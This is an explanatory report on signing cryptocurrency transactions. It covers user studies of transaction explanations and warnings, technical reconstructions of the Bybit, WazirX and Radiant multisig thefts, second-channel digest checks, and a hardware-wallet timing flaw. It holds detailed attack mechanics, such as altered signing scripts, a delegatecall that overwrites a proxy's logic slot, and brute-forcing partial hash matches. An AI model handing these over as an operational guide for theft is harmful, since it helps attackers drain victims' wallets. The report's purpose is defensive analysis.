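Qin and Duan describe two groups of 64 people, but the signing rates match groups of 52 and 51, and some of their statistical tests also imply a total of about 103. They don't explain what happened to the other 25 people. With the smaller groups, 17 of 52 people signed the phishing request on the ordinary screen and 9 of 51 signed it with the decoder. A simple test gives about an 8% chance of a gap at least that large if the decoder made no difference, so the evidence that it helped against phishing is weak. The evidence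 is much stronger for the unlimited approval, which 19 people signed on the ordinary screen and 5 signed with the decoder.

The average accuracy is also hard to reproduce. The four requests with a defined right answer average 62.5% without the decoder and 87.8% with it. Adding the two medium-risk requests, and counting a signature as correct for them, gives 65.4% and 78.1%. Accuracy is higher with the decoder either way. The text gives average completion times of 46.8 seconds without the decoder and 53.6 with it, but the table gives 52.5 and 53.5, so it isn't clear whether the decoder slowed people down.

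Participants had no money at stake, which probably made them behave unusually. About 40% of those with the ordinary screen refused a routine login or NFT creation, and few people could use these services if they did that in real life. Participants may have been suspicious because they knew they were in a study. If so, people would sign more phishing requests in ordinary use than participants did.

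The sample was unusual too, since 66% of participants had an IT background. This may matter less than it seems, because Panicker and colleagues found that people's self-rated programming and blockchain skills made no significant difference to their understanding of transfers.

A bigger problem is that the decoder group got the explanations and the coloured labels together. Participants mentioned the risk labels most often in their comments, so the colours may account for much of the effect. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a long field experiment with simulated phishing emails, found that short and detailed warnings both helped, with no significant difference between them. But an email warning only has to make someone suspicious, while a wallet's explanation also has to show users what they are agreeing to.

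Finally, the study tested only accurate explanations. One participant said of the decoder, "If it ever got something wrong, that would be worse than no explanation". On average, people signed 35% of the high-risk requests without the decoder and 14% with it, and they signed 89% of the low-risk requests with it. If they also signed 89% of harmful requests that the decoder wrongly described as harmless, it would have to misdescribe fewer than roughly 28% of harmful requests to reduce harmful signatures overall. An attacker who found a reliable way to fool the decoder could easily exceed that rate, because attackers choose which requests to send.

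### Other tests of explanations and warnings

In *TxSum*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested explanations written by MATEX, a system of language model agents that drafts a description of a transaction and checks it against the record of what the transaction did. They split 20 active users into two groups and showed each person five malicious transactions from real attacks and five harmless ones. One group used an ordinary block explorer, a website for inspecting transactions, and the other also saw the explanations. The group with explanations rejected 88% of the malicious transactions, compared with 36% in the other group, and mistakenly rejected 8% of the harmless ones, compared with 12%.

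This is a large effect, but each group had only ten people, and a block explorer is a weaker comparison than a modern wallet with its own warnings. People who saw the explanations correctly identified the danger only 72% of the time, so some of the 88% rejected a transaction without understanding the threat.

In a separate evaluation, experts judged that MATEX described the outcome correctly for 76% of transactions. It sometimes left out small fees or approvals that didn't appear in the execution record. Many such errors would be harmless, but a signer who isn't told about an approval could lose all of their tokens.

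The largest of these experiments tested simpler changes. Guan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Wallet-Based User Intervention for Approval Phishing Mitigation*, divided 364 people between a control group and four interventions:

- A suggested spending cap made people significantly more likely to limit the allowance.
- An active warning about the spender significantly increased cancellations of phishing requests.
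- A passive warning about the spender also increased cancellations, but not significantly.
- A delay before the user could confirm significantly increased cancellations.

In 23 interviews, people struggled to interpret suspicious signs and focused on the transaction's outcome rather than the details of the approval. Victims' behaviour with real money suggests a similar problem. Chen and colleagues examined 5,000 victims of approval phishing and found that only 26% later revoked the thief's permission. Another 33% moved their funds to a new address, and the rest apparently did neither.

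The result for the delay suggests that a pause can help even if it adds no information. *When Friction Helps* (Chen, Lougaris and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a blockchain version of Connect Four. In one mode, players had to confirm every move in their wallet, and in the other, the software approved moves automatically. Among 39 people who played both modes in a balanced order, the win rate was 21.2% with confirmation and 9.5% without it. Players sometimes cancelled a move at the confirmation step and chose another. Of 66 such changes, 30 improved the move, 21 made no difference and 15 made it worse.

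The result may not carry over to signing, because a bad move in a game is a different kind of mistake from missing a false address. It still shows why researchers shouldn't rely on people's opinions of a prompt. Across the whole study of 109 people, players preferred automatic approval and thought they played better with it.

Research on checking addresses has mostly tested software. In *Ethereum Crypto Wallets under Address Poisoning*, Guan and Li (2025) created two addresses with the same first four and last four characters. They tried to send funds to the false one from 53 wallets, and only three displayed a clear warning. In *No Wallet for Old Tricks*, Muzammil, Shah and Nikiforakis (2026) added a warning to MetaMask for unfamiliar addresses that resemble ones the user has dealt with. The modified wallet detected every confirmed attack in their test set. Neither result shows how many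 people would notice the false address unaided, or heed the warning.

### Habituation

*I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), a study of security notifications, reports that most quantitative research finds people dismiss these notifications more often than experts would like. Some researchers blame habituation, in which people respond less to a warning after seeing it many times, while others think people misunderstand the warning. These causes call for different remedies, since a clearer explanation won't help someone who has stopped reading.

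Wallet experiments have hardly tested how people respond when harmful requests are rare. Qin and Duan's participants saw six requests, two of them high-risk, and half of the transactions in the MATEX test were malicious. In ordinary use, harmful requests are much rarer. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and a wallet wrongly warns about 1% of the harmless ones, its user will see about ten false warnings for every harmful request. Users could soon start clicking through even fairly accurate warnings.

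*Personalized Guidelines for Design, Implementation and Evaluation of Anti-phishing Interventions* (2023) recommends showing fewer warnings and making phishing warnings look different from standard ones. *Safety Nudges* (2026), which tested risk notices for chatbot users, similarly suggests concentrating on serious concerns and cutting repetition. It also calls for longer field tests to see whether people keep paying attention once the novelty wears off. In its own test, every participant had the period without notices first, so other changes over time could explain the results.

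### A procedure for testing a prompt

A better test of a signing prompt could go like this:

1. **Choose matched requests.** Pair each harmful request with a harmless one that looks similar, such as the same approval for a thief and for a genuine exchange. Decide the right answer to each in advance, and make most of the requests harmless.
2. **Separate the parts of the prompt.** Randomly assign people to the ordinary screen, the risk label alone, the explanation alone, or both.
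3. **Put money at stake.** Let participants earn money by completing legitimate transactions and lose it by signing harmful ones. Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023), in *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*, offer a model from bank payments, with paid participants who faced both legitimate and fraudulent payments.
4. **Measure both kinds of error.** Report how many people sign each harmful request and how many refuse each harmless one. Ask them what they think the request will do, and let them choose "check first" as well as "sign" or "reject".
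5. **Make some explanations wrong.** Describe a few harmful requests as safe and a few harmless ones as dangerous, while leaving evidence on the screen that a careful reader could use to spot the error. If people sign more of the misdescribed harmful requests than they do with no explanation, the test has measured the cost of trusting the prompt. Tell participants afterwards which explanations were false.
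6. **Repeat the test over several weeks.** Mix harmful requests into a long run of ordinary ones, and compare the error rates at the start and the end. Keep a control group throughout, so that general learning doesn't look like an effect of the prompt.
7. **Recruit enough people.** Detecting a fall in phishing signatures from 33% to 18% with 80% probability takes about 130 people in each group. Publish the number of people behind every percentage.

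## How Bybit's signers approved a disguised transaction

On the night of 21 February 2025, three Bybit executives approved what looked like a routine transfer between two of the exchange's own wallets. Their signatures gave thieves control of a multisig wallet holding about 401,347 ether and several related tokens, worth $1.4 billion to $1.5 billion. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record until October 2026, when Binance lost about $6.3 billion.

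The thieves altered the web page where the signers read the request. They didn't steal a key or exploit a bug in the multisig's contract.

### From a developer's laptop to the signing page

Bybit used Safe's contract for its multisig and Safe's website to propose and approve transactions. The attackers first compromised the laptop of a Safe developer, one of the few people with extensive access to Safe's systems. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* summarises what Safe and the security firm Mandiant found. On 4 February the developer downloaded a software project that looked like a stock investment simulator, probably because an attacker had persuaded them to, and the attackers gained control of the laptop. Exactly how the attackers contacted the developer is unclear, partly because the attackers later deleted their malware and the laptop's command history.

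Safe hosted its website on Amazon's cloud service, where the developer had to log in again with a second factor every 12 hours, according to CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack*. The attackers tried to register their own second-factor device and failed. They then stole active session tokens, the temporary credentials a service issues after a successful login, which let them in without passing the second-factor check themselves. They kept to the developer's working hours, so their activity looked normal. Elastic's *Bit ByBit*, which recreates the intrusion in a laboratory, dates their first access to the cloud account to 5 February, two weeks before they changed anything on the site.

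The attackers deployed two malicious contracts on 18 February, according to Ledger's *Learning From The Bybit/Safe Attack* (2025). They also rehearsed the theft. BlockSec, a blockchain security company, found that they had set up their own Safe multisig, replaced its program, and withdrawn the same kinds of assets that Bybit's held.

According to an investigation quoted by Richardson (2025) in The Daily Hodl, a script file on Safe's website was replaced at 15:29 UTC on 19 February. The altered script checked which multisig the visitor had open and acted only for two addresses, Bybit's and one that probably belonged to the attackers. Everyone else got the normal site, which helps explain why nobody raised the alarm in the almost 47 hours before the theft. If either of two particular accounts tried to sign, the script reloaded the page instead, which Ledger describes as a way to avoid detection.

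### One request on the page, another in the wallet

Every two or three weeks, Bybit moved ether from this multisig to a wallet it used for daily business. In its coverage of a livestream by Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, CriptoNoticias put the planned transfer at about 13,000 ether in one article and 30,000 in another.

Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct what happened next for the security consultancy NCC Group. When a Bybit signer clicked to sign the transfer, the script went through these steps:

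1. It saved a copy of the real request.
2. It replaced the destination, the amount of ether, the data, the type of call and a fee setting with the attackers' values.
3. It sent the altered request to the signer's wallet for approval.
4. Once the signer had approved, it restored the original details and attached the new signature to them.

The page then sent the transfer and the mismatched signature to Safe's server, where the next signer's page would load them. Safe later added a check that rejects such mismatches, so Rivas and colleagues infer that the server accepted this one.

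The same substitution happened for each signer. Safe's contract accepts a transaction from any address if it has enough valid signatures, so the attackers could submit the altered request themselves with the three signatures. *RiskTagger* (2025), a study of how thieves launder cryptocurrency, gives the time of the transaction as 14:13:35 UTC.

Two minutes after the transaction ran, the attackers put a clean script back on Safe's website. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports that the security firm Sygnia still found the altered script in the browser caches of every computer the signers had used. Public web archives had also saved copies during the two days it was in place.

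### Decoding the request

These are the main differences between the transfer that Bybit intended and the request that its executives signed:

| Field | Intended transfer | Signed request |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Another Bybit wallet | `0x9622…7242`, a contract the attackers had deployed |
| Ether | 13,000 or 30,000 | 0 |
| Data | Presumably empty | `transfer(0xbdd0…9516, 0)` |
| Operation | 0 (call) | 1 (delegatecall) |

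The data starts with `a9059cbb`, the same selector as in the transfer of 100 USDT decoded earlier. A decoder that relies on the selector alone would describe the call as sending zero tokens to `0xbdd0…9516`, which is pointless but looks harmless. But the `transfer` function in the attackers' contract, which was not a token, ignored the amount and wrote the address into storage slot 0.

A contract keeps its permanent data in numbered slots, and its compiled code refers to them by number. A delegatecall runs a function on the storage of the contract that makes the call, so the attackers' function wrote to slot 0 of Bybit's multisig. An ordinary call would have written to slot 0 of the attackers' own contract, and Bybit would have lost nothing.

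Slot 0 of a Safe proxy holds the address of its logic contract. The theft therefore took a single write:

1. Bybit's proxy forwarded the attackers' transaction to Safe's genuine logic contract.
2. The genuine code checked the three signatures against the altered request and found them valid.
3. It ran the attackers' `transfer` function as a delegatecall.
4. The function overwrote slot 0 with `0xbdd0…9516`, the address of a second malicious contract.

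Cyfrin's *Unpacking the $1.4 Billion Bybit Hack* shows from blockchain data that slot 0 held the address of Safe's standard contract one block before the transaction and the attackers' address one block after it. The multisig still had the same address and balance, but the code that required three signatures no longer ran.

The new code had functions that let the attackers withdraw ether and tokens without any signatures. BlockSec's *#2 Bybit Incident* (2026) lists five withdrawals: ether, 90 USDT, and three tokens that represent staked ether (90,375 stETH, 15,000 cmETH and 8,000 mETH). *RiskTagger* values the staked tokens at about $329 million and the ether at a little over $1 billion.

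### What the signers' devices showed

The altered script and the signed request are public, so there is little doubt about what the executives signed, but it is less certain what they saw, especially on their hardware wallets.

Rivas and colleagues assume that Safe's page displayed the intended transfer. This fits both the script, which restored the original details, and Zhou's account that he had checked the site's address and the transfer's destination and that both looked right.

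Zhou signed last, with a Ledger device. According to CriptoNoticias, he said the device didn't show the destination clearly. It showed a block of codes, which he looked at but not in full detail. He described only his own device, so his account doesn't establish what the other two signers saw.

Rivas and colleagues reproduced both requests in MetaMask and showed how the message appears on a Trezor Model T, a hardware wallet that can display typed data field by field. The two requests look much alike unless the reader understands the technical values. The most important difference is the operation value, which changes from 0 to 1. But the Trezor display isn't evidence of what a Ledger showed, and the researchers leave open whether Bybit's devices could display typed data.

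How far the signers were at fault depends partly on what their devices displayed. If the devices listed the transaction's fields, a careful person could have noticed the unfamiliar destination, the zero amount and the delegatecall. Careful reading would not have helped if the devices showed only hashes, and the signers could only have refused to sign or compared the hash with one calculated on a separate computer. Zhou's phrase "block of codes" fits either case. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* cites an executive at the analysis company Chainalysis who said the signers approved without verifying the full details on the device, which assumes that the device displayed them.

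Even a signer who noticed the delegatecall might have approved it. Rivas and colleagues found that Bybit had made a similar, legitimate delegatecall on 14 January to transfer mETH tokens, and they suggest that signers could have mistaken the February request for another of these. But in February the company wanted to move ether, and a plain ether transfer doesn't need a function named `transfer`, and its amount can't be zero.

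### Why the safeguards didn't stop it

Bybit's multisig had six owners and needed three signatures. A threshold like this works well against a stolen key or a dishonest employee, because the other signers can refuse, but much less well when all the signers depend on the same source of information. Sygnia found the altered script on every computer used for the signing, so the attackers deceived every signer with one compromised file. Zhou may also have felt safer because two colleagues had already signed, though he hasn't said so.

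*The Bybit Incident*, written for Check Point by Barda, Ziakin and Vanunu (2025), partly blames Safe's design, which collects owners' signatures off the blockchain instead of having them vote on-chain. On-chain voting alone probably wouldn't have helped much, because the same page would have prepared each vote and could have replaced its contents.

Cold storage keeps private keys offline, and Bybit's keys apparently stayed secret. But the multisig wallet was a contract on a public blockchain, and anyone with enough signatures could use it. Bybit had to produce those signatures every few weeks to refill its everyday wallet, so the attackers could wait for the next refill.

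The hardware wallets also worked as designed. They kept the keys secret and gave the signers their best chance of discovering the fraud. BlockSec points out that the details on the Ledger screens would have differed from those on the page, but that people have trouble interpreting complex multisig data on a small screen.

EIP-712 typed data is meant to let signers read what they are signing. The domain correctly identified Bybit's multisig, but the inner call was in the `data` field, which EIP-712 leaves as raw bytes. The operation field contained only the number 1, with no explanation of what it meant.

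Bybit also had an automated fraud detection system that looked for suspicious withdrawals, according to Communications of the ACM, but the system probably didn't cover changes to Safe's website. Oded Vanunu of Check Point told the magazine that such systems often look for unusual transaction patterns and can miss a transaction that a deceived employee has properly approved.

### What would have caught it

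#### A descriptor

With a good ERC-7730 descriptor for Safe's contract, the wallet could have labelled the operation as a delegatecall and briefly explained the danger. For the inner call, the wallet would have looked for a descriptor of the contract at `0x9622…7242`. It would have found none, unless the attackers had published a misleading one and the wallet accepted descriptors that no trusted auditor had approved. A wallet that labelled the inner call by its selector alone would have displayed "transfer", which was the attackers' disguise.

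The most useful screen would have clearly warned about the delegatecall and shown that the destination was unknown. A signer expecting to send thousands of ether to a Bybit address would have had a good chance of noticing the problem. Requiring three signatures would also have given much more protection if each signer had used a separate, trustworthy screen. In Qin and Duan's experiment, people with the explanatory panel still signed about one in seven high-risk requests. If three signers each had that chance of missing the problem, and their mistakes were independent, all three would miss it about once in 340 attempts. The true risk would be higher because the mistakes of colleagues who expect the same routine transfer aren't independent.

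Ledger argues that the system it sells to companies would have made a similar attack impossible. The system decodes each request in secure hardware, shows it on dedicated devices and allows only whitelisted destinations. "Impossible" is too strong for any defence that relies on people reading screens. The whitelist is more convincing, because it would reject an unknown contract even if every signer approved it.

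#### A simulation

Simulating the transfer shown on the page would have been useless or even misleading, because it would have confirmed that the ether was going to the right place. The simulation had to use the request that reached the devices. That request was a message, not a transaction, but it contained the whole call, so a simulator could have built the transaction from it and treated the signatures as valid.

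The result would have depended on what the simulator reported. The signed transaction didn't move any assets, and the attackers' `transfer` function didn't log a transfer event, so a preview limited to balance changes would have been blank. That should have alarmed anyone who expected thousands of ether to leave, but a busy signer might have dismissed it as a technical fault. A simulator that compared storage before and after the transaction would have detected that the multisig's program had changed, and a simple rule could have triggered a serious warning.

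#### A ban on delegatecall

If the multisig had rejected every delegatecall, this transaction would have failed regardless of what anyone read or signed, so a ban is the most reliable of the three remedies against this attack. But it would also block Safe users' legitimate uses of delegatecall, such as combining several actions in one transaction. Bybit itself had used delegatecall in January.

A ban wouldn't have been enough to stop attackers who still controlled the page. They could have substituted an ordinary transfer of the multisig's entire ether balance to their own address, or an ordinary call that changed its owners. Signers who didn't read their device screens would have approved those too. An ordinary transfer is at least easier to show clearly, since signers only need to check the recipient and the amount.

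Rivas and colleagues go further, arguing that Bybit needed only to send ether and standard tokens, and that a contract limited to those two actions would have been safer than Safe's general-purpose one. Such a contract could have used typed messages with a plain recipient and amount, and no nested call for the wallet to decode. This seems a good argument for a wallet with such a narrow job. But Bybit would have had to write or commission new code, and a bug in it could have lost the same money, whereas many other organisations use Safe's contract and researchers have examined it closely.

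#### Checks outside the signing screen

Rivas and colleagues also suggest an internal service that tests each transaction against fixed policies. But the attackers submitted the final transaction themselves, so a service that checked only what Bybit sent to the blockchain would have missed it. A service that monitored Safe's server could have detected that the first signature didn't match the stored transfer while the attackers still needed two more signatures.

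Syed and colleagues propose a protocol that separates payments from changes to the wallet itself, so permission to make a routine payment can't authorise an upgrade. They identify the Bybit substitution as the kind of operation that would need separate approval. Their prototype rejected all 1,200 bad requests in its tests and accepted all 3,000 good ones, but these were artificial records with the important fields already extracted. The prototype doesn't decode disguised requests like the one Bybit received, which would be the harder part.

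Another possible defence was for the page to list the expected hash of each script it loads, so that the browser would refuse to run a script that didn't match. In CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability*, Yu Xian, founder of the security company SlowMist, says this basic check would have stopped the attack. Rivas and colleagues say this is true only if the attackers couldn't also edit the page that lists the hashes. Safe seems to have kept the whole site in the same cloud storage, so the attackers might have changed the hash as well.

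### The dispute over responsibility

Forensic investigators at Sygnia traced the malicious code to Safe's infrastructure and found no compromise of Bybit's, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*. Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), published on the day of the theft, had said that the attackers appeared to have compromised the devices of several Bybit signers.

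Bybit's press release *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* (June 2025) also attributes the theft to "a compromised external multi-signature service" and denies any breach of the exchange's own infrastructure.

Safe accepted that the attackers had got in through a developer's machine. Its team added in a statement (Safe Ecosystem Foundation, 2025) that outside researchers had found no vulnerabilities in its contracts or its website's source code. This is consistent with Sygnia's findings, because the attackers changed the copy of the script that the site delivered to browsers. Bybit's signers ran that copy, so clean source code didn't protect them. Safe also called the difficulty of verifying transactions an industry-wide problem, which is true but doesn't explain how access to one laptop let attackers change its site.

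CryptoSlate collected criticism of Safe and Bybit. Jameson Lopp of Casa, which sells wallet security, said that no developer should keep keys to live systems on their own machine, and that several employees should be involved in each release. Mudit Gupta of Polygon Labs asked why a single developer could change Safe's live website and why nobody was monitoring it for changes. Hasu, a strategist at the research company Flashbots, blamed Bybit. He argued that signers should always assume the front end is compromised, and that they had no excuse for not verifying a message that moved more than $1 billion.

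Bybit's choice of supplier also drew criticism. In a New York Times article carried by the Oman Observer as *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), Charles Guillemet of Ledger, which sells an alternative, said Safe's free tool suited hobbyists better than an exchange with billions in deposits. Rahul Rumalla, Safe's chief product officer, replied that some of the largest organisations in the industry relied on Safe for their treasuries. But heise online's *Biggest theft in history* quotes Zhou as saying, "We should have switched to a better system and moved away from Safe."

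The theft depended on failures at both Safe and Bybit. Safe let one person's credentials change a page that many organisations relied on, and Bybit trusted that page with more than $1 billion. Hasu's argument is still more useful for anyone in charge of a large wallet, because they can change how they check what they sign but can't secure a supplier's laptops. Bybit also had some warning, as Trail of Bits lists similar attacks on the exchange WazirX, which lost $230 million in July 2024, and on Radiant, which lost $50 million that October.

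Yavas and Brömme (2026) conclude in *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* that Bybit's approval process gave signers no independent way to verify what a transaction contained. They therefore attribute the theft to a design failure as well as a compromised supplier. This would make it less fair to put most of the blame on the three people who signed.

Bybit didn't recover the stolen funds and used outside financing to restore its reserves, according to *TradFi firms are increasingly warming to cryptocurrencies, says Bybit CEO Ben Zhou* (Ang, 2026). It has since started using hardware security modules, tamper-resistant machines that store keys. Zhou told Ang, "Unless there's a physical break-in, no one will be able to touch tokens." This claim is hard to accept as stated, because the 2025 thieves took the tokens without physically breaking in or extracting a key. A security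 module would stop a disguised request only if it also decoded the request and enforced rules about what it may sign.

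## Checking the request through a second channel

A second channel lets a signer work out what the hardware wallet should display without relying on the page or the computer that loaded it. Bybit's signers needed one because the attackers' script changed only what went to the hardware wallets. The page still displayed the right recipient, so reading it more carefully wouldn't have exposed the attack. Using a second channel usually means rebuilding the transaction on another machine and comparing digests. A digest is 64 hexadecimal characters however large the transaction is, so a person can compare one in full.

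### A procedure for large payments

Suppose a company wants to send 5,000 ether from its Safe multisig to another of its wallets. Each signer could take these steps:

1. Get the intended action from a source other than the signing page, such as a written payment order confirmed by phone. The signer needs the recipient's full address, the amount and the network.
2. Rebuild the transaction on a second computer that hasn't loaded the signing page and that nobody uses for email or chat.
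3. Compute the transaction's digests there. *ERC-8213*, a draft standard from Cyfrin for displaying digests, names several tools that can do this, including safe-hash and swiss-knife.
4. Open the request on the usual computer, send it to the hardware wallet, and compare every character of the digest on the device with the one on the second computer.
5. Simulate the transaction on the second computer. If the digests match, that computer holds the data that the device is about to sign, so the simulation tests the right request. It should show 5,000 ether leaving and no change to the multisig's owners or program.
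6. Sign.

The second step takes the most care. The sample Safe transaction that Rivas and colleagues reproduce has ten fields that go into the hash. For a plain ether transfer, `data` is empty and `operation` is 0. The signer can read `nonce`, the multisig's current counter, from the blockchain. Four of the other fields control a refund that the multisig can pay to whoever submits the transaction. They should normally be zero, because an attacker could use a huge refund to take money even when the recipient and amount are correct.

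If the digests differ, the signer should reject the request on the device, then look for the cause on the second computer. The cause may be harmless, such as a typing mistake or an old counter value, but trying again on the usual computer could give an attacker another chance to collect a signature.

### Safe's three hashes and ERC-8213

A signer may see three different hashes for one Safe transaction:

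| Hash | Computed from | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|
| Domain hash | The chain's number and the multisig's address | The request is for the right multisig |
| Message hash | The transaction's ten fields | The contents are the same |
| Safe transaction hash | `0x1901`, the domain hash and the message hash | Both of the above |

The key signs the Safe transaction hash. The domain hash is the same for every transaction from a given multisig, so checking it alone achieves little. At Bybit, the domain hash would have matched, and only the message hash and the Safe transaction hash would have been wrong.

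The tool also needs the version of the Safe contract that the multisig uses, because early versions left the chain ID out of the domain. The PyPI page for Cyfrin's tool clearsig, *Convert EVM calldata to human-readable output using ERC-7730 descriptors*, lists the version among the inputs for a Safe hash.

Software makers use different names for these values. Safe calls the final hash `safeTxHash` in one part of its interface and something else in another, and OpenZeppelin calls it a typed data hash in its code. *ERC-8213* would standardise the name "EIP-712 digest" and have every wallet offer to show the digest for typed data.

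The draft gives an example to show why its author doesn't expect people to read the whole message. In it, a Safe multisig user approves a token and deposits it in Aave in one batch. The full message filled three screens on a GridPlus device and eight on a Trezor. A Ledger cut the message off before the end but showed the domain and message hashes.

For ordinary transactions, the draft defines a calldata digest:

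```
calldataDigest = keccak256( length of calldata ‖ calldata )
```

The length takes up 32 bytes. The formula omits the chain on purpose, so that the same calldata has the same digest on every network. It also omits the destination and the amount of ether. Suppose someone deposits 50 ether in a lending service by calling its `deposit` function. An attacker could replace the destination with their own contract and leave the calldata unchanged. The digest would still match, and the attacker's contract would keep the ether. The signer therefore has to check the network, destination and ether amount separately on the device. The EIP-712 digest of a Safe transaction covers all three.

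One participant in the *ERC-8213* discussion objected that showing people any hash wouldn't help much, because informed consent requires a readable description. The draft's author replied that descriptions can mislead. "Swap 5,000 USDC for at least 1 ETH" doesn't establish that the token is the real USDC, and if the screen shows full addresses instead, the signer has to compare them by eye. The author also conceded that the standard doesn't solve blind signing and is meant for security staff and technical users. The two methods seem complementary, since a signer can use a descriptor to understand the data and a digest to check that it exactly matches the version they examined.

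Another participant described a way to tie the description shown to the user to the transaction. The hardware wallet would hash the description it had displayed and add that hash to the call, and the contract would reject the call if the description was wrong. A dishonest website could still make the user waste a fee, but it couldn't get a falsely described transaction through. Developers would have to build this check into every contract, and it wouldn't help with a contract the attacker had written.

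### What a matching digest proves

A full match is strong evidence that the device and the second computer hashed the same data, but it protects the signer only if the second computer's data came from a reliable source. If a signer copies all the fields from a page that openly lists a malicious request, both machines will hash that request and the hashes will match. An "expected hash" on the signing page doesn't help either, since a forged page can show the hash of the forged transaction.

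Matching the digest also doesn't show what the transaction will do. The digest covers the destination's address but not the code there, so it can match even if the transaction calls a thief's contract, or a proxy whose owner later replaces its code.

Checking only part of a hash is much less secure than it looks. If people compare only the first four and last four characters, an attacker needs a malicious transaction whose hash matches those eight characters, which takes about 4.3 billion attempts on average. The attacker can keep changing a field that doesn't affect the theft, such as a gas limit, and hash the result each time. An ordinary computer can make that many attempts within hours. Scammers already make lookalike addresses in the same way.

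*ERC-8213* suggests showing the digest as emojis, such as a duck and a flag, which people may find easier to compare. Participants in the thread noted that many devices can't display emojis. One also warned against using words, because the only list of words people expect on a hardware wallet is the recovery phrase, which gives access to the keys.

### When three signatures amount to one check

Companies require several signatures partly so that one person can catch what another misses. Suppose each of three signers misses a bad request 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, of the time. But if all three rely on the same forged page, which shows no sign of the fraud, the chance that they all miss it is close to 100%.

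Most groups of signers are only partly independent. If there is a 50% chance that the attacker controls something all the signers depend on, all three will fail to notice the malicious request about 67% of the time. Requiring five signatures instead of three lowers this only to 58%, and no number of signatures can bring it below 50%. Giving one signer a separate source of information could help more than adding two signers who read the same page.

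Adding owners without raising the threshold can make a wallet easier to compromise. Radiant required signatures from three of eleven people, and Halborn, a blockchain security company, points out that this gave the attackers more targets. If an attacker has a one in five chance of infecting each person's laptop, the chance of infecting all three laptops in a group of three is 0.8%, while the chance of infecting at least three in a group of eleven is 38%.

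#### WazirX

The Indian exchange WazirX lost about $230 million on 18 July 2024 from a Safe multisig that it managed through the custody company Liminal. In a statement quoted by Nairametrics (2024), WazirX said that its team held five of the six keys and Liminal held the other. A payment typically needed signatures from three WazirX signers, all of whom used Ledger devices, and then one from Liminal. The wallet also had an allow-list of destinations.

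WazirX said its staff signed something different from what Liminal's interface displayed. *A deep dive of the $230 Million WazirX Compromise* identifies the signed request as a delegatecall that replaced the multisig's program, the same method thieves used on Bybit seven months later.

Liminal's *Update on WazirX Incident* gives the company's account of how the attacker collected the signatures:

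1. A WazirX signer tried to send some GALA, a token. Liminal's server supplied the correct transaction hash but received a different hash and a signature on it. It rejected the transaction and displayed an error.
2. A second signer tried to send GALA, and the same thing happened.
3. A third signer approved a USDT payment that already had two valid signatures. The new signature was for the malicious transaction instead. Liminal added its own signature and submitted the payment, which failed on the blockchain because one signature was invalid.
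4. The attacker put the three stray signatures together on the malicious transaction, and Liminal's system provided the fourth.

If this is right, Liminal's server compared hashes and found two mismatches, but only after people had signed. A rejected request doesn't advance the multisig's counter, so the signatures stayed valid. An error like this should stop all signing until someone explains it. The owners can then use clean computers to execute a harmless transaction with the same counter value, which cancels the exposed signature.

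Liminal denies any breach of its systems and blames three infected machines at WazirX, which disputes this account. According to Inc42's *WazirX’s Crypto Heist* (2024), the exchange considered two explanations, a breach at Liminal or malware on all three signers' devices, and thought the first more likely. Inc42's *Forensic Probe Reveals WazirX’s Systems & Laptops Not Compromised* reports that Mandiant, which WazirX hired, found no evidence of compromise on the laptops used for signing.

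Both companies have an interest in the answer. Liminal left its audit logs and screenshots out of the published report, so outsiders can't check its sequence of events. Mandiant's finding supports WazirX's account but isn't conclusive, because a skilled attacker may leave no trace. In both accounts, the signers relied mainly on an interface that displayed the wrong transaction. If the Ledger showed a hash, rebuilding the payment separately and comparing its hash with the one on the device should have exposed the difference in either case.

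#### Radiant Capital

Radiant, a lending service, lost about $50 million on 16 October 2024, although its signers had checked more than most signers do. They simulated transactions with Tenderly and verified the payload data, according to a company update quoted in The Record's *North Korean hackers behind $50 million crypto heist of Radiant Capital*. Radiant said these checks showed "no obvious discrepancies".

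The intrusion began on 11 September, when someone posing as a former contractor sent a Radiant developer a file on Telegram and asked for feedback. The developer shared it with colleagues. Crowdfund Insider's *Radiant Capital Shares Update After Sophisticated Cyberattack Leading to $50M in Losses* reports that the file opened a normal-looking PDF while installing malware on their Macs. Mandiant attributed the attack to a group linked to North Korea.

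The malware left the genuine transaction displayed in Safe's interface and sent a different one to the hardware wallets. The signers simulated and verified the displayed transaction, so their results were accurate for that transaction but didn't cover the one they were signing. The hardware wallets received the malicious data, but Halborn says blind signing kept the signers from detecting it there. Because transactions sometimes failed in normal use, the attackers could also collect signatures while transactions appeared to fail, without raising suspicion.

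Radiant called the threat "virtually invisible" during normal review. That was true of checks on the infected computers, but a digest computed on a clean machine wouldn't have matched the one for the malicious transaction. A colleague's laptop might not have been clean, because one shared file had infected several of them. The attackers also removed traces of their malware within three minutes of the theft, so a later inspection may find little.

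Hacken, another security company, puts the loss from the attack itself at $48 million, with another $5–6 million taken through unlimited allowances.

### Testing the trusted screen

The wallet should draw the approval prompt itself, from the bytes it is about to sign, in a place where the application requesting approval can't write. The application must not draw the prompt, because a single altered script could then falsify both the request and its description, as happened at Bybit. A browser wallet's own window is a weak choice because a website can draw a convincing copy of it. A hardware wallet's separate screen is much better.

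The wallet must also stop the application from changing the data while the prompt is open. In August 2026, Ledger disclosed a flaw that let an attacker make such a change.

#### The timing flaw

A security bulletin from Ledger (2026) explains the flaw, which worked like this:

1. The computer sends a transaction to the device. The app displays it and waits for the user to decide.
2. While the user is reading, malicious software sends the first part of another command. This overwrites some of the values the app is going to sign.
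3. The software never sends the rest of the command, so the device shows no error and the original text stays on the screen.
4. The user approves what they see, and the app signs the altered values.

An attacker had to control the connection to the device, through malware, a malicious wallet program or a web page with access to the USB port. The private key stayed safe, but a user who meant to approve a small transfer could sign an unlimited approval instead. Ledger says it has no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw against users.

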